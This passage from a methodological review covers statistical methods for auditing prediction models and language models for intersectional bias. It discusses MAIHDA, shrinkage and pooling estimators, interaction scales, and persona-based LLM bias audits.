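*Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* (Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues, 2020) challenges the common practice of reading a stratum's residual as the effect of the intersection itself. Bauer and colleagues summarise their simulation as casting doubt on the intersectional interpretation of both the residuals and the main effects.

An invented example shows why the interpretation is tricky. Four groups are equally large, and a condition affects 40% of Black women and 20% of each other group.

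| Group | Rate | Sum of main effects | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
| White women | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
| Black men | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
| Black women | 40% | 35% | +5 points |

A conventional regression with white men as the reference group would show no effect of being a woman, no effect of being Black, and an interaction of 20 points for Black women. In the best-fitting additive pattern, women and Black people each have a rate 10 points higher, and the residual is only 5 points for both Black women and white men. Treating the residual as the extra harm to Black women would understate that harm by three quarters and imply that white men suffer the same extra harm. With many strata, the residuals would also shrink towards zero.

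Both sets of numbers describe the same four rates. Evans, Leckie and Merlo replied to the criticism in 2020, and the later tutorial repeats their main arguments. In a conventional regression, each coefficient is a comparison with the reference group, usually the most privileged one. In MAIHDA, the main effects describe the overall pattern across all strata, and each residual measures how far a stratum departs from it. Evans and colleagues also stress that estimating interactions is only one of three aims, along with mapping each stratum's average and measuring the variation within and between strata.

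This defence of the model is fair, but it doesn't justify the way many people interpret the model's results. A residual of 5 points correctly describes how far a stratum lies from the average pattern, but it isn't an estimate of what being a Black woman adds.

Wilkes and Karimi questioned the method again in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?* (2024), and Evans and five co-authors published a response the same year. Main effects often explain nearly all the variation (Leckie and colleagues put the PCV between 60% and 95% in most applications), and a recurring concern is what to conclude when they do. Evans and colleagues answer that a PCV near 100% does not refute intersectionality, which they regard as a framework for choosing comparisons and not as a testable hypothesis. They also caution that a high PCV can hide a single stratum with a large interaction, and that shrinkage can hide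 real interactions in small strata.

### Tests against known answers

In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) recommend MAIHDA for estimating each stratum's rate, although Lizotte is one of the critics of the residuals. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes for 192 intersections, with some interactions built in, so they knew the true rate in each. The outcome affected about 3% of people in some versions and 15% in others. They drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 2,000 to 200,000 people, and scored each method by its average error across intersections, counting small and large ones equally.

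With 50,000 people or more (at least about 260 per intersection), nearly every method that allows for interactions was more accurate than the main-effects regression. With 2,000 or 5,000 people (about 10 or 26 per intersection), MAIHDA was the most accurate of these methods, while cross-tabulation, regression with every interaction, and random forests (averages over many decision trees) were the least accurate. In one setting with 2,000 people, the regression with every interaction produced a result in only 17% of the datasets.

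The decision tree most common in intersectional research, CART, almost never split the data, so it almost always gave every intersection the same rate. CTree and CHAID, which use significance tests to decide on splits, did moderately well.

Despite its advantage in small strata, MAIHDA was no more accurate there than a plain main-effects regression, which ignores the interactions in the data. With ten people per stratum, MAIHDA shrinks the residuals so much that its estimates are nearly the same as the regression's. MAIHDA did better than the regression in some of the additional tests, in which half of the people had the outcome.

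Main-effects regression and MAIHDA can give different estimates on real data. Mahendran and colleagues estimated rates of high blood pressure in 60 strata from an American survey of 9,576 people. For Black men over 60 with incomes above the poverty line, main-effects regression gave 76.5% and MAIHDA gave 65.3%. The choice of method moved this estimate by about 11 points, but the true rate is unknown, so the comparison can't show which method was more accurate.

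Leckie and colleagues used algebra instead of simulation to compare raw means with the null and main-effects models. One of their cases has 10 people in each stratum, a VPC of 15% and a PCV of 90%. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, their formulas give these results:

| Estimate | Spread between strata (true value 39) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 48 points | 29 points |
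| Null model | 31 points | 23 points |
| Main-effects model | 37 points | 11 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the stratum means. Raw means exaggerate the inequality, and the null model understates it. The main-effects model also understates it slightly but has by far the smallest error. Raw means are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples, but any one of them may be badly wrong. The main-effects estimates are biased towards additivity but vary much less. The three methods give increasingly similar estimates as strata grow.

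These results depend on an assumption that favours the method. Leckie and colleagues, who include its main developers, assume that the main-effects model correctly describes the population and that its parameters are known. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, also generated their data from such a model, using real results on a physics test, and found that MAIHDA's advantage over raw means grew as strata became smaller. The simulation by Mahendran and colleagues is the more independent test because its data came from a different formula.

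Shrinkage also reduces false alarms. Leckie and colleagues cite a 2019 simulation in which the main-effects model wrongly flagged fewer strata than either the null model or raw means. MAIHDA has still produced false alarms in audits of language models. Maximum likelihood, the fastest way to fit the model, ignores the uncertainty in the estimated variances and coefficients, so its intervals are too narrow and too many residuals look significant. Bayesian fitting avoids this.

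### The cost to a group that is badly off

The pull shrinks real disadvantage as well as differences due to chance. If the true rate among the six people in the earlier example is 50%, the null model will estimate 22.6% on average, and someone looking for groups in need of help will pass over them. In the case Leckie and colleagues analyse, with 10 people per stratum, the main-effects model keeps only 15% of a stratum's departure from additivity. A group that scores 30 points below the sum of its attributes' separate effects will appear, on average, to be only 4 or 5 points below it.

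The formulas also show that, in that example, the raw mean is more accurate than the MAIHDA estimate only for a stratum more than about 34 points from its additive prediction. Under the model's assumptions, fewer than one stratum in a hundred is that far away. This is a good reason to prefer MAIHDA for describing a whole population, but it is less reassuring to an auditor trying to find the one group in a hundred.

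Mahendran and colleagues found that, for an outcome with a prevalence of about 15% and a sample of 2,000, MAIHDA's estimate for one of the 192 intersections was on average 12.4 percentage points too low. The worst average error for cross-tabulation was 2.5 points. But cross-tabulation's estimates for a typical intersection varied by about 13 points from sample to sample, compared with about 2.4 points for MAIHDA. With 5,000 people, MAIHDA's largest underestimate was still 11.7 points.

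The smallest strata often consist of people who belong to several minorities at once. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the very small strata all belong to one racial or gender group, because the model would then pull that group's estimates toward the average more strongly than those of larger groups.

Adding attributes makes the pull stronger. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, combined eight attributes in a survey of more than 42,000 people in European research organisations. Of 5,760 possible strata, 1,127 contained anyone, and 39% of those contained one person. For a stratum of one, the weight on the raw result equals the VPC. At a VPC of 5%, the reported estimate therefore gives 95% of the weight to a prediction from the stratum's attributes, based almost entirely on other people's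 data.

One way to limit the damage is to add a fixed term for an interaction that theory or earlier data suggest, such as one between race and gender, if the data can support it. The estimates then shrink towards a more realistic target. Leckie and colleagues accept that people who care more about avoiding bias than about reducing total error may prefer raw means. Evans and colleagues recommend publishing a table of every stratum with its size, its observed and predicted outcomes, and the part of the prediction that comes from interaction. Readers can then see that a group of six had a raw rate of 50% and an estimate of 22.6%, and decide whether to collect more data on that group.

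## Estimating a model's performance on small groups by pooling data

An auditor can fit a multilevel model to a prediction model's errors, much as health researchers fit one to illness. For accuracy, each person's outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Other measures are harder to model this way. The false negative rate gives an outcome only for true cases, and the AUROC gives none for individuals because it compares pairs of people. Most audits also cover several measures, and each needs its own multilevel model.

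But an auditor often also has the model's scores, which show how close each decision was. Suppose a group includes 20 patients who did not return to hospital, and the model flagged none of them. Their observed false positive rate is 0%, but if scores for such patients follow a normal distribution whose mean is two standard deviations below the threshold for flagging, the model will flag about 2.3% of them in the long run.

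### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues do not model individuals at all. They calculate the measure for each group and fit a regression to those results, so the method works for any measure that gives one number per group. In the diabetes data, the steps are:

1. Calculate the raw result $Z_a$ for each of the 32 groups.
2. Estimate how much chance affects each result. A tiny group cannot supply this figure itself, because if the model is right about all six members, their data show no variation. The method therefore assumes a variance of $\sigma^2/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the group's size, and estimates one $\sigma^2$ from all the groups.
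3. Describe each group by a list of features $\phi^a$. Ten features indicate a single race, age band or sex, and 32 indicate one full combination each. Seven explanatory features cover the group's medical history (such as its average number of emergency visits in the past year) and the shares of its members who were and were not readmitted.
4. Choose an intercept $\theta_0$ and coefficients $\theta$ to minimise

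$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\bigl(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The first term measures how far the estimates are from the raw results and gives large groups more weight. The second, the lasso penalty, increases with the absolute values of the coefficients. With $\lambda = 0$, the 32 combination features let the estimates match the raw results exactly. With a very large $\lambda$, every coefficient is zero and all groups get the same estimate, a weighted average of the raw results. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth.

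With a moderate penalty, the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A coefficient for being over 80 adds to the penalty once and can improve the fit for eight groups, whereas a coefficient for Hispanic women over 80 can improve it for only one. The regression therefore tends to explain differences by single attributes where possible.

MAIHDA shrinks a group's departure by multiplying it by a weight, while the lasso subtracts an amount from it, which is $\lambda\sigma^2/2n_a$ if the other coefficients stay fixed. If a group of six has a raw rate of 50%, the other features predict 20%, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.16, then with $\lambda = 20$ the lasso subtracts 26.7 points from the 30-point departure and estimates a rate of 23.3%. It would reduce any departure smaller than 26.7 points in this group to zero. For a group of 400, it subtracts only 0.4 points.

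The assumption about variance is a weak spot because it gives two groups of 100 equal weight even if one has 5 true cases and the other has 40. The precision of a false negative rate depends on the number of true cases, so the second group should get more weight. Herlihy and colleagues point out that wrong weights make the estimates less efficient, but that the estimates still approach the true values as the groups grow.

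Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for lasso estimates, because the penalty biases them by design. Herlihy and colleagues instead use the lasso only to select features. They then refit the regression with no penalty on the selected features and a milder one on the rest, and get the interval by repeating the procedure on resampled residuals.

### Simpler and more elaborate alternatives

The James–Stein estimator, which dates from 1961, pulls every group towards the overall average $\bar Z$ by the same proportion. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues test, the estimate for group $a$ among $G$ groups is

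$$\bar Z + \left(1 - \frac{(G-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_h n_h(Z_h-\bar Z)^2}\right)(Z_a - \bar Z)$$

with the bracket set to zero if it is negative. If 32 groups differ only by chance, the sum averages about $31\sigma^2$ and the formula keeps about 6% of each group's difference from the average. If the sum is twice as large, it keeps 53%. The drawback is that a group of 6 and a group of 600 keep the same share.

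Empirical Bayes corrects this by using the same shrinkage weight as MAIHDA's null model and estimating the variance between groups from the data. It ignores which attributes the groups share. Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for either estimator in this setting.

Model-based metrics (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) use the scores. The auditor fits a Bayesian regression to the distribution of scores among cases and non-cases in each group, with effects shared between related groups. The auditor then simulates many scores from the regression and uses them to calculate the AUROC, false positive rate or any other score-based measure, without refitting. Miller and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart-risk scores for five million people, so they knew the true values. With a sample of 10,000, at least one version of the regression was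 more accurate than the raw estimates in all six scenarios, and the gains were largest in small groups. The intervals were slightly too narrow.

Foulds and colleagues estimate the chance of each outcome in each group by training a classifier to predict the outcome from protected attributes alone. A Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of rates, and calculating $\varepsilon$ or the weighted gap for each set shows how uncertain the fairness measure is. They tried several classifiers, including a hierarchical logistic regression that lets a group's rate differ from what the separate effects of its attributes add up to when the group has enough data. With a tenth of the census training data, the raw rates gave the true outcome a typical probability of 63%, and the best classifier, a neural network, gave it 65%. This is a small gain, and the comparison tested how well the methods predict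 outcomes, not how accurately they estimate $\varepsilon$. Because different classifiers give different estimates, they also average the estimates, giving more weight to classifiers that predict better.

### The diabetes experiment

Herlihy and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict readmission within 30 days, using a quarter of a large set of American hospital records. They treated the other 73,988 admissions as the whole population so they could calculate the true value of every measure. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 20% of patients. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from this population and estimated six measures for each of the 32 groups: selection rate, accuracy, false negative rate, false positive rate, AUROC and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are readmitted).

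Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all had much lower average errors than the raw estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be the most accurate in these small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the larger ones. The three differed only slightly, so an auditor who only needs point estimates could reasonably use the simplest. The advantage of structured regression is that it also provides confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

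Model-based metrics did worse than those three methods. Their intervals were the narrowest but too often failed to contain the true value. The comparison put them at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Herlihy and colleagues left the 32 combination features out of the model of the scores, so it could not represent a group that differed from what its attributes and medical history predicted. Miller and colleagues also advise revising a model that fits badly. In their own test on the same hospital records, with a different prediction model, the method's estimates were often more accurate than the raw ones.

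Statistical tests found differences between groups in selection rate, accuracy and false positive rate, but none in false negative rate, AUROC or positive predictive value. Even with pooling, the intervals for the false negative rate remained wide and mostly overlapped. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the sample was too small to tell whether the model misses the same share of cases in every group.

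Even without pooling, the intervals depend on how the variance is estimated. When Herlihy and colleagues calculated each group's variance from its own members alone, the standard intervals missed the true value far too often. The intervals were accurate when all groups shared one $\sigma^2$.

### Speech recognition and repeated measurements

The other experiment concerned automatic transcription by Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The measure was the word error rate, the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. The four groups were defined by race (Black or white) and sex. Herlihy and colleagues first treated each of 4,282 audio snippets as a separate observation and reproduced the results of an earlier study. Black men had the highest error rate, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression moved the estimates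 for Black men and white women slightly towards the middle.

But only 105 people had recorded the snippets, about 41 each, and a system that mishears a speaker in one snippet will probably mishear them in others. If the error rates of two snippets by the same speaker had a correlation of 0.3, the 4,282 snippets would carry about as much information as 330 independent ones. When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's snippets and analysed the averages, the intervals became much wider and the estimates shrank further. An interaction between race and sex, which the analysis of snippets had supported, was no longer detectable. Pooling alone cannot correct for this, so an auditor has to count the speakers, not just the snippets, before choosing how far to shrink the estimates.

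### Borrowing from other users of the same model

A successor method, *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), treats each group's true error as a sum of normally distributed effects. With two attributes,

$$\mu_{\text{group}} = \text{shared} + \text{sex} + \text{age} + \text{this combination}$$

The method estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be, then shrinks the raw results accordingly. If performance varies by sex but not by age, the estimate for a group of women draws mainly on data from other women. The method needs no cross-validation, because a formula estimates the expected error directly from the group results.

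SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and James–Stein on the diabetes records and on census data, where the tested model was a large language model predicting people's incomes. On voice recordings, SureMap did about as well as James–Stein. Most of the improvement came from the shared and single-attribute effects. In one test on census data, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

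SureMap can also pool data across organisations that use the same model. It needs only each group's result and size and an estimate of the variance, so a hospital could take part without sharing patient records. Khodak and colleagues tested this on an income model trained in California, treating 50 other American states and territories as separate organisations. Pooling halved the error of the raw estimates for a typical organisation, improved the estimates for all but two, and helped even when only one other organisation contributed data.

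### Multilevel models in recent evaluations

Several evaluations from 2026 use multilevel models, although not always for intersectional groups. *DEPART* (2026) separates the variation in language models' accuracy into parts due to the language, the combination of language and model, and the combination of language and benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result, so estimating each separately would be unreliable. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) asks people to choose between language models and estimates an overall rating for each model, adjusting for participants' age, ethnicity and politics. These adjustments are simply added together, so the estimates would miss a preference found only among young Asian Democrats.

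Adu Bonsu (2026) audited two models that predict deaths in intensive care to find the patient groups where their AUROCs differed most. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* covers 158 groups and uses empirical Bayes only as a secondary analysis. Three quarters of the single-attribute groups had enough patients for a reliable comparison, but only 31% of the two-way combinations and none of the three-way ones did. In simulated groups of 25 on which the two models performed equally well, the unpooled procedure reported a difference 61% of the time. Adu Bonsu suggests shrinkage as a stopgap for a group of concern, or alternatively collecting more data or restricting the model's use.

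### When pooling misleads

Pooling helps when related groups are alike in the way the method assumes. In simulations by Miller and colleagues where some scores depended on combinations of race and age, a regression with only separate effects for each attribute gave much less accurate AUROC estimates than the raw data, even for some of the larger groups. They recommend checking whether the regression predicts held-out scores better than a smooth curve fitted to the group's own scores, and using the raw estimate if it does not. This check detected the faulty regression, but it is likely to be weak for the smallest groups, since a curve fitted to six scores also predicts badly.

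One pooling model can also give more accurate estimates than another but less reliable uncertainty intervals. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated American school test scores for small racial groups within states. The standard model gave each state its own average but assumed the same gaps between racial groups everywhere. Among the ten states least like the rest, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 50% of the time. A more flexible model, which lets the gaps vary between states, raised this to 93%, but its average error was 10.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the standard model. An audit that pools several hospitals and assumes the same racial gap in each could have the same problem.

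Choosing the penalty by average error does not protect an unusual group, and Bi and colleagues warn that the average can conceal errors for a small group. In the diabetes data, nearly the same $\lambda$ gave the most accurate selection rates for small groups as for large ones. This is reassuring about small groups in general, but not about a group that differs from all its neighbours.

Like MAIHDA, all these methods shrink real gaps between groups. Khodak and colleagues caution that this could make a model look fairer than it is and advise reading the confidence intervals along with the estimates. Intervals for the gaps between groups need particular care because pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another.

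Pooling reduces only the error due to chance. If all six Hispanic women over 80 had been patients at one unusually good hospital, a narrower interval would make a misleading estimate look more certain. Miller et al. and Herlihy et al. both removed admissions with missing demographic details before their experiments, so neither the raw nor the pooled estimates can show whether the model works worse for patients whose race was not recorded.

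## Telling an interaction from the sum of separate disadvantages

Pooling gives an auditor a better estimate of how often a model fails Black women, but it does not show whether the model fails them because it does badly on women and on Black people, or because of something particular to Black women.

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for white men, 20% for white women, 30% for Black men and 50% for Black women. The simplest claim is that Black women are the worst-served group. That would still be true if Black men's rate were 49%, even though sex would then make almost no difference among Black people. A stronger claim is that Black women do worse than both white women and Black men, so neither sex nor race alone accounts for their result. But two separate disadvantages would produce that pattern by adding up. There is an interaction only if Black women do worse than the combined effects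 of sex and race predict, and testing for that requires a rule for combining the effects.

### Adding, multiplying and odds

The observed error rate is 10% for white men, 20% for white women, 30% for Black men and 50% for Black women. Adding the increases for being a woman (10 percentage points) and being Black (20 points) to the white men's rate predicts 40% for Black women, while multiplying that rate by the corresponding ratios (2 and 3) predicts 60%. An auditor who works with differences will therefore report an extra harm to Black women, while one who works with ratios will report that the two disadvantages partly overlap.

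| Rule for combining the effects | Predicted error rate | Observed rate of 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 40% | higher |
| Multiply error rates | 60% | lower |
| Multiply odds, as logistic regression does | 49% | about the same |
| Multiply accuracy rates | 38% | higher |

The last row uses the share of correct decisions (90%, 80% and 70%) instead of the share of errors. Two auditors who both multiply can reach opposite conclusions if one counts errors and the other counts correct decisions. Adding gives the same conclusion either way. If both attributes have an effect, a rate that exactly matches the sum cannot also match the product, so a finding of "no interaction" applies only to the scale used.

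The additive scale has the advantage of expressing an interaction as a number of people. Among 1,000 Black women, the model makes 500 errors, 100 more than adding the separate effects of sex and race would predict. The additive scale also fits Crenshaw's phrase that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Other writers have used the multiplicative scale. Evans and colleagues associate adding with "double jeopardy" and multiplying with the "multiple jeopardy" that the sociologist Deborah King described. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the four error rates, so that readers can calculate any of these predictions.

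### Testing for an interaction

On the additive scale, the interaction in the example is 50 − 30 − 20 + 10, or 10 points. It is much harder to detect than the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, because it is smaller and its estimate combines the sampling error of four rates instead of two. With 100 people in each group, the 40-point gap between Black women and white men is about seven standard errors, while the 10-point interaction is 1.2. An auditor needs fewer than 20 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and about 560 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

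Herlihy and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests. They fit one regression with separate effects for race and sex, and another that adds interaction terms. An F-test then shows whether the extra terms reduce the squared error by more than chance would. The test can detect an interaction but can't identify which group it affects. MAIHDA's residuals estimate the interaction for each group, though the estimates are heavily shrunk where data are scarce. The choice of regression also determines the scale on which the interaction is measured. For the four rates above, a linear model would leave a residual for Black women and a logistic one would leave almost none.

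In the speech-recognition data, the interaction between race and sex disappeared once Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's recordings, but the separate effects of race and sex remained. They conclude that the harms are additive, but note that they may have missed a real interaction.

The tests were also run on artificial data with a known structure. They detected a built-in interaction between age and race, and found no significant interaction when the two effects only added. But they also found a highly significant interaction in data where the result depended only on how many diagnoses a group's patients had. One possible reason is that the regression used an estimate of this number from a sample of each group. An apparent interaction can therefore reflect some other factor that the auditor has measured imprecisely.

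### The single-attribute criterion

Many audits of language models call a combination of attributes intersectional if it fares worse than each attribute alone, without calculating the result expected from the attributes' separate effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this criterion leads audits to report interactions that do not exist.

Suppose a model rates fictional people, and compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, which puts her $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points from the Hindu man. A criterion that flags a group when this distance is larger than the distance for either attribute alone would flag Muslim women, even though the two effects don't interact.

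The criterion can also miss real interactions. If one attribute raises a score by 10 points and the other lowers it by 10, the two effects sum to zero. An interaction of 5 points would then leave the group with both attributes 5 points from the reference. That is closer than a group with either attribute alone, so the criterion would not detect the interaction.

A statistically significant result does not necessarily show an interaction. Auditors commonly shuffle the identities among the personas and check whether a real group stands out from the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the separate effects of sex and religion, so a group can stand out because sex and religion each matter, even if they do not interact.

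### The additive screen

Rahul and colleagues propose a replacement, the Additive Intersectional Screen, which looks at every pair of values from two different attributes:

1. Fit a regression to the model's answers with a separate effect for each value of each attribute and no interactions.
2. For each group, average the differences between the actual answers $y_i$ and the predicted answers $\hat y_i$ of its $n$ personas. Each persona has answers on several measures, so the average is a list of numbers, and the group's score is the length of that list:

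$$\delta = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-\hat y_i)\right\|$$

3. Make 2,000 comparison datasets. In each, keep every persona's predicted answers and flip the sign of the difference at random. In a group with an interaction the differences lean the same way, so the flips cancel them. The separate effects stay in place.
4. Adjust each score for the group's size, and flag the group if its score is higher than the highest score in 95% of the comparison datasets. This is meant to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%.

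To test the screen, they needed data in which they knew which interactions were real. They rebuilt the answers of three language models so that each attribute kept its own effect but no two attributes interacted. This gave 150 datasets of 738 groups, in which every flag is a false alarm. In other versions they planted interactions and counted how many each method found.

| | Usual criterion, shuffled identities | Usual criterion, sign-flip test | Additive screen |
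|---|---|---|---|
| False groups per dataset | 66.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Datasets with a false alarm | 100% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Planted interactions found | 48% | 32% | 84% |
| Flags that were correct, with interactions planted | 6% | 99% | 99% |

The middle column shows that the shuffling causes the false alarms, since they disappear when the same criterion is used with a better test. The misses come from the criterion itself. Both methods found at least 90% of the moderately large interactions that pushed a group further in the direction its separate effects already took it. When the interaction was at a right angle to that direction, the criterion found 35% and the screen 97%.

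The 84% probably overstates the screen's performance. The planted pattern copied one that the screen had already found in real answers, and Rahul and colleagues say this makes the comparison unfair. A regression with an interaction term for each measure and standard errors that allow for unequal noise found 76% of the same interactions and was almost as reliable. The evidence that auditors need this particular screen is weaker than the evidence against the usual criterion, which is very strong.

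### Thirteen models and 10,000 personas

For their audit, Rahul and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Each person appears in a short scene, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry. Thirteen open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, then rated each person on 82 statements from questionnaires about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression.

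On scores for nine traits, the usual criterion flagged 52 of the 738 groups (7.1%) in an average model, even with a significance test, and the additive screen flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about 9 groups were on both lists, so the criterion missed most of the groups the screen flagged.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation were the largest source of interactions in every model. They made up only 12 of the 738 groups but a third of the screen's flags. All 13 models treated both queer and heterosexual transgender personas differently from what would be expected from each label's separate effect.

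The differences were small in questionnaire points. A typical model gave a queer transgender persona 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict. The direction of the differences also changed with the prompt wording. The anxiety score was lower than predicted in 10 of the 13 models under the original wording. When Rahul and colleagues reworded every prompt for 12 of the models, it was lower in only 5 with one rewording and 1 with the other. Interactions between gender identity and orientation still appeared in most models. When five models rated a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, only about half of the flagged groups were reproduced. An auditor can thus say with some confidence where these models' treatment of identities is not additive, but not whether the combination makes a persona's ratings better or worse.

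### Rounded answers and false alarms

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction in the answers even when the effects on the model's underlying score simply add. Suppose the underlying score for some statement is 2.2 for a persona with neither of two attributes, and scores above 2.5 round to 3. If each attribute adds 0.2, a persona with one of them scores 2.4 and still gets a 2, while a persona with both scores 2.6 and gets a 3.

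Every method that Rahul and colleagues tried on rounded data raised false alarms. MAIHDA reported at least one false interaction in 97% of the datasets, an ordinary regression with interaction terms did so in all of them, and the additive screen did so in 20%. The comparison puts MAIHDA at a disadvantage because it makes no correction for testing 738 groups, and it ran on only 30 of the datasets because it is slow. When there were real interactions, MAIHDA found about as many as the screen (76% against 78%), but only 28% of its flags were correct, against 72% for the screen.

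The screen's 20% false-alarm rate is four times the intended rate, and it leaves out an average of about three groups per dataset in which rounding alone created a detectable interaction. Counting those groups as false alarms raises the rate to 40%. Rahul and colleagues advise confirming individual flagged groups with a model designed for ordered answers.

### What invented people can show

An auditor who writes the test cases can make as many members of a group as the budget allows, so a group need not be as small as the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data. But 10,000 personas were too few for one pair of attributes. The 31 castes and communities and six classes made 186 combinations, with an average of 54 personas each, and 47 combinations had fewer than the minimum of 50 that Rahul and colleagues had set.

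Their main audit accordingly found few interactions involving caste. They then tested one directly by writing the same persona in four versions that differed only in caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class). As a comparison, they used neighbouring age and class labels, where they expected little interaction. The models' ratings of the poor Dalit persona departed from the sum of the separate caste and class effects about four times as much as ratings did in the comparison, and the departure was reliably larger in 12 of the 13 models. Models typically rated this persona more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the sum predicted. The main audit had missed the effect because its groups were too small, so a group that an audit does not flag may still be treated unfairly.

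Audits that use personas still need a correction for multiple tests when they compare hundreds of groups, their results still depend on the scale, and someone still has to choose the categories. Assigning persona attributes independently also produced contradictory people, such as a man described as lesbian, and the contradiction itself may affect a model's answers. In nearly every model, the scene in which a person appeared affected the answers more than any identity label did.

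The results also do not show harm to anyone, because no real person received a rating and no decision followed from one. It is unclear whether a higher conscientiousness score for a poor Dalit persona would help or hurt poor Dalit people in practice. To find out, an auditor would need to test a task with consequences, such as ranking job applicants or advising patients.

Some audits compare groups without predicting what the separate disadvantages would add up to. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, store security talks to a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist, and the model has to say who was not involved in theft. If the text does not reveal this, the right answer is "unknown". The models usually chose it,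 which left few other answers for calculating a disparity.

When the text did give the answer, the models were more accurate on questions combining race and class if the right answer fitted a stereotype, but on questions combining race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if it went against one. These results show that accuracy varies with identity, but they cannot show an interaction, because Boufaied and colleagues kept only questions in which the two people differ on both attributes. This excluded the questions that could have measured the effect of race or class separately. They say they are studying differences between groups, not the fuller meaning of intersectionality.

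### Fairness measures and the source of a gap

The standard intersectional fairness measures do not distinguish an interaction from the sum of separate disadvantages either. Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested this in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, using simulated loan decisions for applicants of two sexes and two races. They generated five datasets of 10,000 applicants: one with no bias, one with bias on a single attribute, one with separate biases on sex and race, one with a bias that affected only Black women, and one with all of these biases together.

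Kanubala and Valera calculated a largest-ratio measure, subgroup fairness and two relatives of differential fairness. All four were close to zero in the unbiased data, higher for the separate biases than for the bias confined to Black women, and highest for the combination. They conclude that the measures respond more to additive bias than to interaction, and that audits may therefore underestimate intersectional discrimination.

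The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how strong they made each bias, and they drew each dataset only once. The more secure result is that all four measures rose steadily whether they strengthened the separate biases or the interaction. This follows from the formulas, which use each group's rate but don't compare it with the additive prediction. If Black women have a 50% error rate, the measures give the same value whether the additive prediction was 40% or 50%, as long as the gaps between groups are the same.

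Their strict definition of intersectional discrimination is also narrow, because it requires an interaction while sex and race each make no difference on average. A model that disadvantages only Black women does not meet it, because women as a whole and Black people as a whole also do worse. The simulated bias against Black women fails to meet it for the same reason. The definition fits only patterns in which the advantages and disadvantages cancel out, like the model that selects every man of one race and every woman of the other.

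### Harm, cause and remedy

A group whose disadvantages only add together is still worse off. If Black women's error rate were 40%, exactly what adding the separate disadvantages predicts, a screen for interactions would not flag them, yet the model would fail them four times as often as white men. Rahul and colleagues accept this and say that auditors must judge harm separately. Establishing the gap takes far less data than establishing the interaction, so an auditor who waited for proof of an interaction would leave many people badly served in the meantime.

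An additive result does not rule out discrimination aimed at a particular combination of characteristics. Evans and colleagues distinguish between what people are exposed to and its effect on a measured outcome. Black women might face a form of discrimination that nobody else does, and their outcomes could still equal the sum of the separate effects of race and gender.

An interaction matters more when someone has to decide what to change. If the effects only add, closing the 10-point gap for women and the 20-point gap for Black people would bring Black women's error rate down from 40% to 10%, the same as white men's. If their rate started at 50%, the same two repairs would leave it at 20%, and the developer would need to address Black women's errors specifically. Herlihy and colleagues suggest using this kind of result to decide which training data to collect next. They also note that poor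 recordings might explain why a speech system makes more mistakes for some speakers. The system would still serve those speakers worse, but the developer would know to work on filtering out noise.

The distinction can also decide whether someone has a legal claim. Kanubala and Valera point out that a person who faces separate discrimination by race and by sex can complain about each, but many legal systems do not recognise discrimination that arises only from a combination. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, in which age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone. A claimant in that position, like the women who sued General Motors, cannot split the complaint into parts that a court would accept.

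## What intersectional audits of clinical models have found

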